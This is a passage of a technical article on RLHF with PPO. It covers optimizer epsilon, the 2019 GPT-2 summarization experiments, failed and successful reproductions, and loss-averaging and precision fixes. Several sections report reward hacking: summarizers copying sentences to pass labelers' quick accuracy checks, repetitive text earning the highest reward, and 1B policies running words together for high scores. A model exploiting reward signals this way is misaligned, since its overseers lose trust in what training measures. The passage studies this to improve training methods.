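Researchers training larger models have since reported that epsilon can determine whether training is stable or fails, with some raising it and others lowering it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), mostly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training often diverged suddenly, and raising epsilon made this less common. They explain that with a very small epsilon, Adam takes steps of nearly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. They settled on $10^{-4}$ for math problems but kept $10^{-8}$ for general instructions. The benefit of a larger epsilon agrees with the post, where the version with the larger early constant was steadier.

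*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, recommends the reverse. Its developers found that an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ could keep training from converging. Most of their gradients were below $10^{-14}$. With steady gradients of that size, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ reduces each step to about a millionth of the learning rate. They lowered epsilon to $10^{-15}$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.95. With the same gradients, the new epsilon raises each step to about 91% of the learning rate. They changed both settings and published no comparison, so the effect of epsilon alone is unclear.

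The two reports are compatible because epsilon's effect depends on its size relative to the gradients, which can differ by many orders of magnitude between training setups. An epsilon copied from another project may therefore have a very different effect.

A large epsilon also makes Adam behave more like plain gradient descent. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows this in a toy problem with a single random action, where Adam with an epsilon of 1.0 closely followed stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, Adam converged much faster in the settings where SGD was slow.

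For language models, losing Adam's separate step sizes may do little harm. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as math problems. Most of the experiments used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value head. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with short answers, SGD averaged 55.8 across six benchmarks and AdamW averaged 55.6. Results with PPO were also close overall, although the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 37.4 with SGD and 43.4 with AdamW on one math test.

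SGD needed a much larger learning rate to do this, so overall step size still mattered. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise found that a higher learning rate made PPO learn faster but less steadily. This suggests that Huang and colleagues might have stabilized the gpt2-xl runs with a lower starting learning rate or a warmup period, without rewriting Adam, though they don't report trying either.

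*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 20 to 50 warmup steps for PPO and GRPO, without a test. Its explanation is partly wrong. It says bias correction amplifies early updates because it multiplies $v_1$ by 1,000, but $v$ is in the denominator, so a larger $v$ makes the step smaller. Ignoring epsilon, Adam's first step would be 3.2 times as large without either correction as with both. A 50-step warmup would cover the updates where the two frameworks' constants differ most, but it would end well before the constants converge.

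In pretraining, where models learn to predict ordinary text, epsilon seems to matter less to the final result. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports similar final performance for values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-15}$, and finds that bias correction helps early in training but barely changes the outcome. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports faster early improvement and steadier gradients after setting epsilon to $10^{-8}$, and notes that some popular training code defaults to $10^{-5}$. The gpt2 runs show a similar pattern, differing clearly in the first updates but little by the end. None of these later works compares the two placements of epsilon in RLHF, so the case for a lasting effect still depends on the gpt2-xl runs.

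## Why did summarization fail, and what did later work establish?

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles and Reddit posts. The Reddit dataset, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), is named after the label users put before a summary of their own post. The model read up to 500 tokens and wrote up to 75. Huang and colleagues could not get similar results from OpenAI's released code, but a Hugging Face team later trained good summarizers with a revised method.

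### The smart copiers

Ziegler and colleagues trained their main summarizers on up to 60,000 human comparisons, and the models learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. The researchers called the models "smart copiers" because their copying was selective. On TL;DR, 28.3% of summaries copied the start of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with an irrelevant preamble. The untuned model skipped preambles too, so this behavior may not have come from the human feedback.

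Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail. But they slightly preferred summaries made by just copying the first three sentences of the text.

Copying makes it easy to be accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the tuned model's TL;DR summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of the untuned model's 30 on each dataset. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. They also suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to pass that test.

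### The failed run

Huang and colleagues report one summarization run. It took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.212 an hour, for a total of about $3,000, and used only around 30% of the GPUs' capacity. The reward rose, but the model did not become a smart copier.

The failed run almost certainly used OpenAI's own code, so a mistake in the rewrite is very unlikely to explain the failure. The run's log is in a project called "lm-human-preferences", the name of OpenAI's repository, while the rewrite's logs are in "lm_human_preference_details". The run also used a rented machine of the type that only OpenAI's code required.

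The ICLR version of the post prints three of the outputs, none of which copies a sentence from its source:

| Reddit post | Model's summary | Score | KL term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant couple, together four years, avoiding relatives | "We're dating now", over and over | 2.09 | 19.45 | 1.50 |
| Defeat in a video game | "Kill them", over and over | 0.79 | 10.82 | 0.46 |
| Value of a trading card | A sensible sentence, then an unrelated news story | −0.48 | 11.37 | −0.82 |

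The most repetitive text scored highest, and the only output with a usable summary scored lowest. That output begins, "Mindcensor is a very good card, but it's not really worth playing." The model then produced an EOS token, but the 2019 code ignores EOS tokens while sampling, so the model went on to write a news story about a jailed family. The reward model probably scored that story along with the summary.

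The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the repetition. The totals imply a KL coefficient of about 0.03, at which the penalty took only 0.59 points from the "dating" response. At 0.15, the starting coefficient in the style tasks, the response would have lost 2.92 points and ended with a total of −0.83.

This failure does not refute the 2019 result, because the released code supports neither the large model nor the online labels that OpenAI used for its main summarizers.

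Of these two differences, model size seems the more likely cause. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a large summarizer on labels collected beforehand. Its summaries were often inaccurate, and labelers preferred the main model's 64% of the time on TL;DR. But its average score on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, was 11.1, against 11.2 for the main model and 10.6 for the untuned one. A model that only repeated a phrase would be unlikely to score so close to the main model. The substitute data or bad luck in a single run could also have contributed.

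### The 2024 reproduction

In March 2024, Shengyi Huang, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues published a follow-up through Hugging Face, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper, by Stiennon and colleagues, rather than the 2019 experiment. The 2020 paper had changed the method considerably.

The new pipeline first trains a model to imitate 116,722 human-written TL;DR summaries. It then trains a reward model on 92,858 comparisons and runs PPO on one million generated summaries. The team trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage.

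The paper lists 25 details, and several differ from the 2019 code:

| Choice | 2019 code | 2024 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the start of PPO | GPT-2 | Model trained on human-written summaries |
| Value predictions | New output layer, starting at zero | Separate network, starting as a copy of the reward model |
| Score normalization | Mean 0 and variance 1 on GPT-2's own text | Mean 0 on human-written summaries |
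| Where the code reads the score | Last position | EOS token |
| Reason for the −1 score | No period (or newline, for summaries) in the required range | No EOS token |
| Optimizer | TensorFlow's Adam | AdamW |

Copying the reward model gives the value network a useful starting point, since both networks estimate how good a summary is. The new normalization sets the average score of human-written summaries to zero, but it no longer fixes the spread of the scores.

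The team lists AdamW with an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ for all three stages and does not mention the earlier post's custom TensorFlow-style optimizer, which suggests they used PyTorch's standard version. If so, copying TensorFlow's formula was necessary to match the old learning curves but not to train a good summarizer.

The reward models improved with size:

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices | 0.628 | 0.669 | 0.689 |
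| Standard deviation across seeds | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5's choices | About 0.4 | 0.726 | 0.767 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so even the largest model was far from perfect. The test data was also harder than the training data because it compared summaries from 241 pairs of sources, while the training data covered only 47.

GPT-3.5, used as the judge instead of people, chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. It also chose the 2.8B and 6.9B models' summaries more often than those of the 1.3B model OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer summaries, and PPO made summaries longer, but PPO summaries still beat those from the imitation-only model at similar lengths.

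### Which details mattered?

The follow-up explains why the EOS token matters. Its reward model learns only from the score at that token, so its scores at other tokens mean little. In one example, the scores along a summary run from −7.04 to 0.24 before reaching 0.65 at the EOS token. A summary without an EOS token therefore has no valid score.

The team's solution, which they call the "EOS trick", is to sample 53 tokens and discard everything after the first EOS token. A summary with no EOS token gets a score of −1. In the Mindcensor example, this would have removed the news story that came after the sentence about Mindcensor before the reward model scored the summary.

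Even with the penalty, a policy that writes low-scoring summaries could get a higher score by never finishing. In two printed examples, the 6.9B reward model gave the 1B imitation model's summaries −3.4 and −4.0, both lower than the score for not finishing. This problem doesn't seem to have occurred, since the team reports that the final models always learned to stop.

The team trained models with and without reward whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At equal lengths, the two versions performed about the same, so whitening seems to have affected length more than quality.

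The team does not explain the shortening, but the arithmetic suggests a cause. Take a 30-token summary with a reward of 3 on the last token and 0 on the others. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.54. Whitening changes each zero to

$$\frac{0-0.1}{0.54}+0.1\approx-0.09.$$

When the average reward is positive and the calculation leaves out padding, each extra token is now penalized, which encourages shorter summaries. If the average is negative, each extra token gets a small bonus instead.

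The paper reports an ablation for only one of the PPO details, whitening. It also compares the reward models with models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which predicted human choices less accurately at all three model sizes.

### High rewards for unreadable text

Two of the 1B runs earned higher total rewards than the others but produced terrible summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had clearly over-optimized the reward and learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

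The KL divergence reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalties were only 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the reward model's score more than made up for them. The total reward already includes the KL penalty, so a rising total does not rule out this kind of failure.

The 1B reward models' accuracy barely varied between seeds, but only some of the policies trained against them collapsed. Accuracy on existing summaries is evidently a poor guide to how a reward model will score the strange text that PPO can produce. With a single seed, the team might have reported either a working 1B summarizer or a complete failure. Ziegler and colleagues saw similar variation in 2019, when one of their descriptiveness models did poorly and they attributed it to "randomness in RL".

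### Earlier experience outside OpenAI

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the gwern project that supplied some of the original settings above, ran into similar trouble with OpenAI's code. It describes three months of work on folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as text. ABC tunes rarely contain periods, so the code gave every sample a score of −1 and the model could learn nothing. OpenAI's paper mentions the penalty for missing periods, but gwern had overlooked what it would mean for music.

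After gwern removed the rule, training kept collapsing into repeated notes, even with the KL penalty back at its original strength. In the final blind test, gwern preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. The project used about 7,400 human ratings and a batch size of 18 instead of 512, so its results are weak evidence against the method. But the repeated notes resemble the repeated phrases in Huang and colleagues' failed run.

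*Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, reports that rescaling rewards made PPO much more stable. It also found that without the KL penalty, the average TL;DR summary grew from 51 tokens to 220, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 58% to 42%.

### Dividing by length

Recent work has found that how programs average the PPO loss also matters. PPO's formula sums the terms for all the tokens in a response. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked five open-source PPO programs, including TRL, and found that all five divide this sum by the response's length.

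Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and each token has an advantage of −1. Dividing by the answer's length makes each token count for −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training discourages the long answer only one-tenth as strongly per token, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones.

This division would have been harmless in the 2019 style tasks, because every continuation had exactly 24 tokens. Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where the length is also fixed. It became a problem only when programmers applied it to responses of varying length.

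GRPO, the method without a value head, includes the same division in its published formula. Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead. On math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing performance. But Dr. GRPO also removes a second normalization, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The comparison also covers only GRPO, not the five PPO programs.

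*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) adds some support. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaging within each response left wrong answers longer than right ones. A method called DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens across all responses to a prompt, so every token counts equally. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often choose whichever averaging method is most stable.

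### Different probabilities from the same model

Modern training systems often use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model. Even with the same parameters, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. PPO assumes that the probabilities match, so the mismatch causes the same kind of error as dropout or a missing temperature setting.

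One remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by a correction:

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t|h_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t|h_t)},$$

where $y_t$ is the token and $h_t$ is the text before it. If the training program gives the token a probability of 0.50 and the generating program gave it 0.40, $k_t$ is 1.25. The correction applies only to the next token. It does not account for how the mismatch affected the text leading up to it.

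*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to rounding in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range of numbers but keeps few significant digits. FP16 is also 16 bits but keeps three more binary digits, which makes rounding errors about eight times smaller. The paper reports that switching to FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch.

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that two programs can get different answers even when both store results in BF16, because they may round at different steps in between. According to the paper, this mismatch can make training collapse.

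### What current libraries include

Many of these fixes are now in the software researchers use. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examined seven open-source training libraries. Six include Dr. GRPO, and five can average the loss over all tokens. Six offer a version of the probability correction that caps large values, and six offer one that excludes tokens with extreme mismatches.

Only 37 of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method between January 2025 and June 2026 had a method in at least one of the libraries. Pan didn't measure how well the methods perform, so inclusion in a library doesn't prove that a method works.

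It is unclear how much the post still influences current libraries. TRL credits both Huang and Von Werra as authors, which is a direct link, but Pan's survey only covers papers from 2025 onward, so it can't be used to trace the older details. TRL's defaults have also changed. Since August 2025 it has averaged the loss over all tokens, and it applies the capped correction whenever vLLM generates the text. It also sets the KL coefficient to zero by default.
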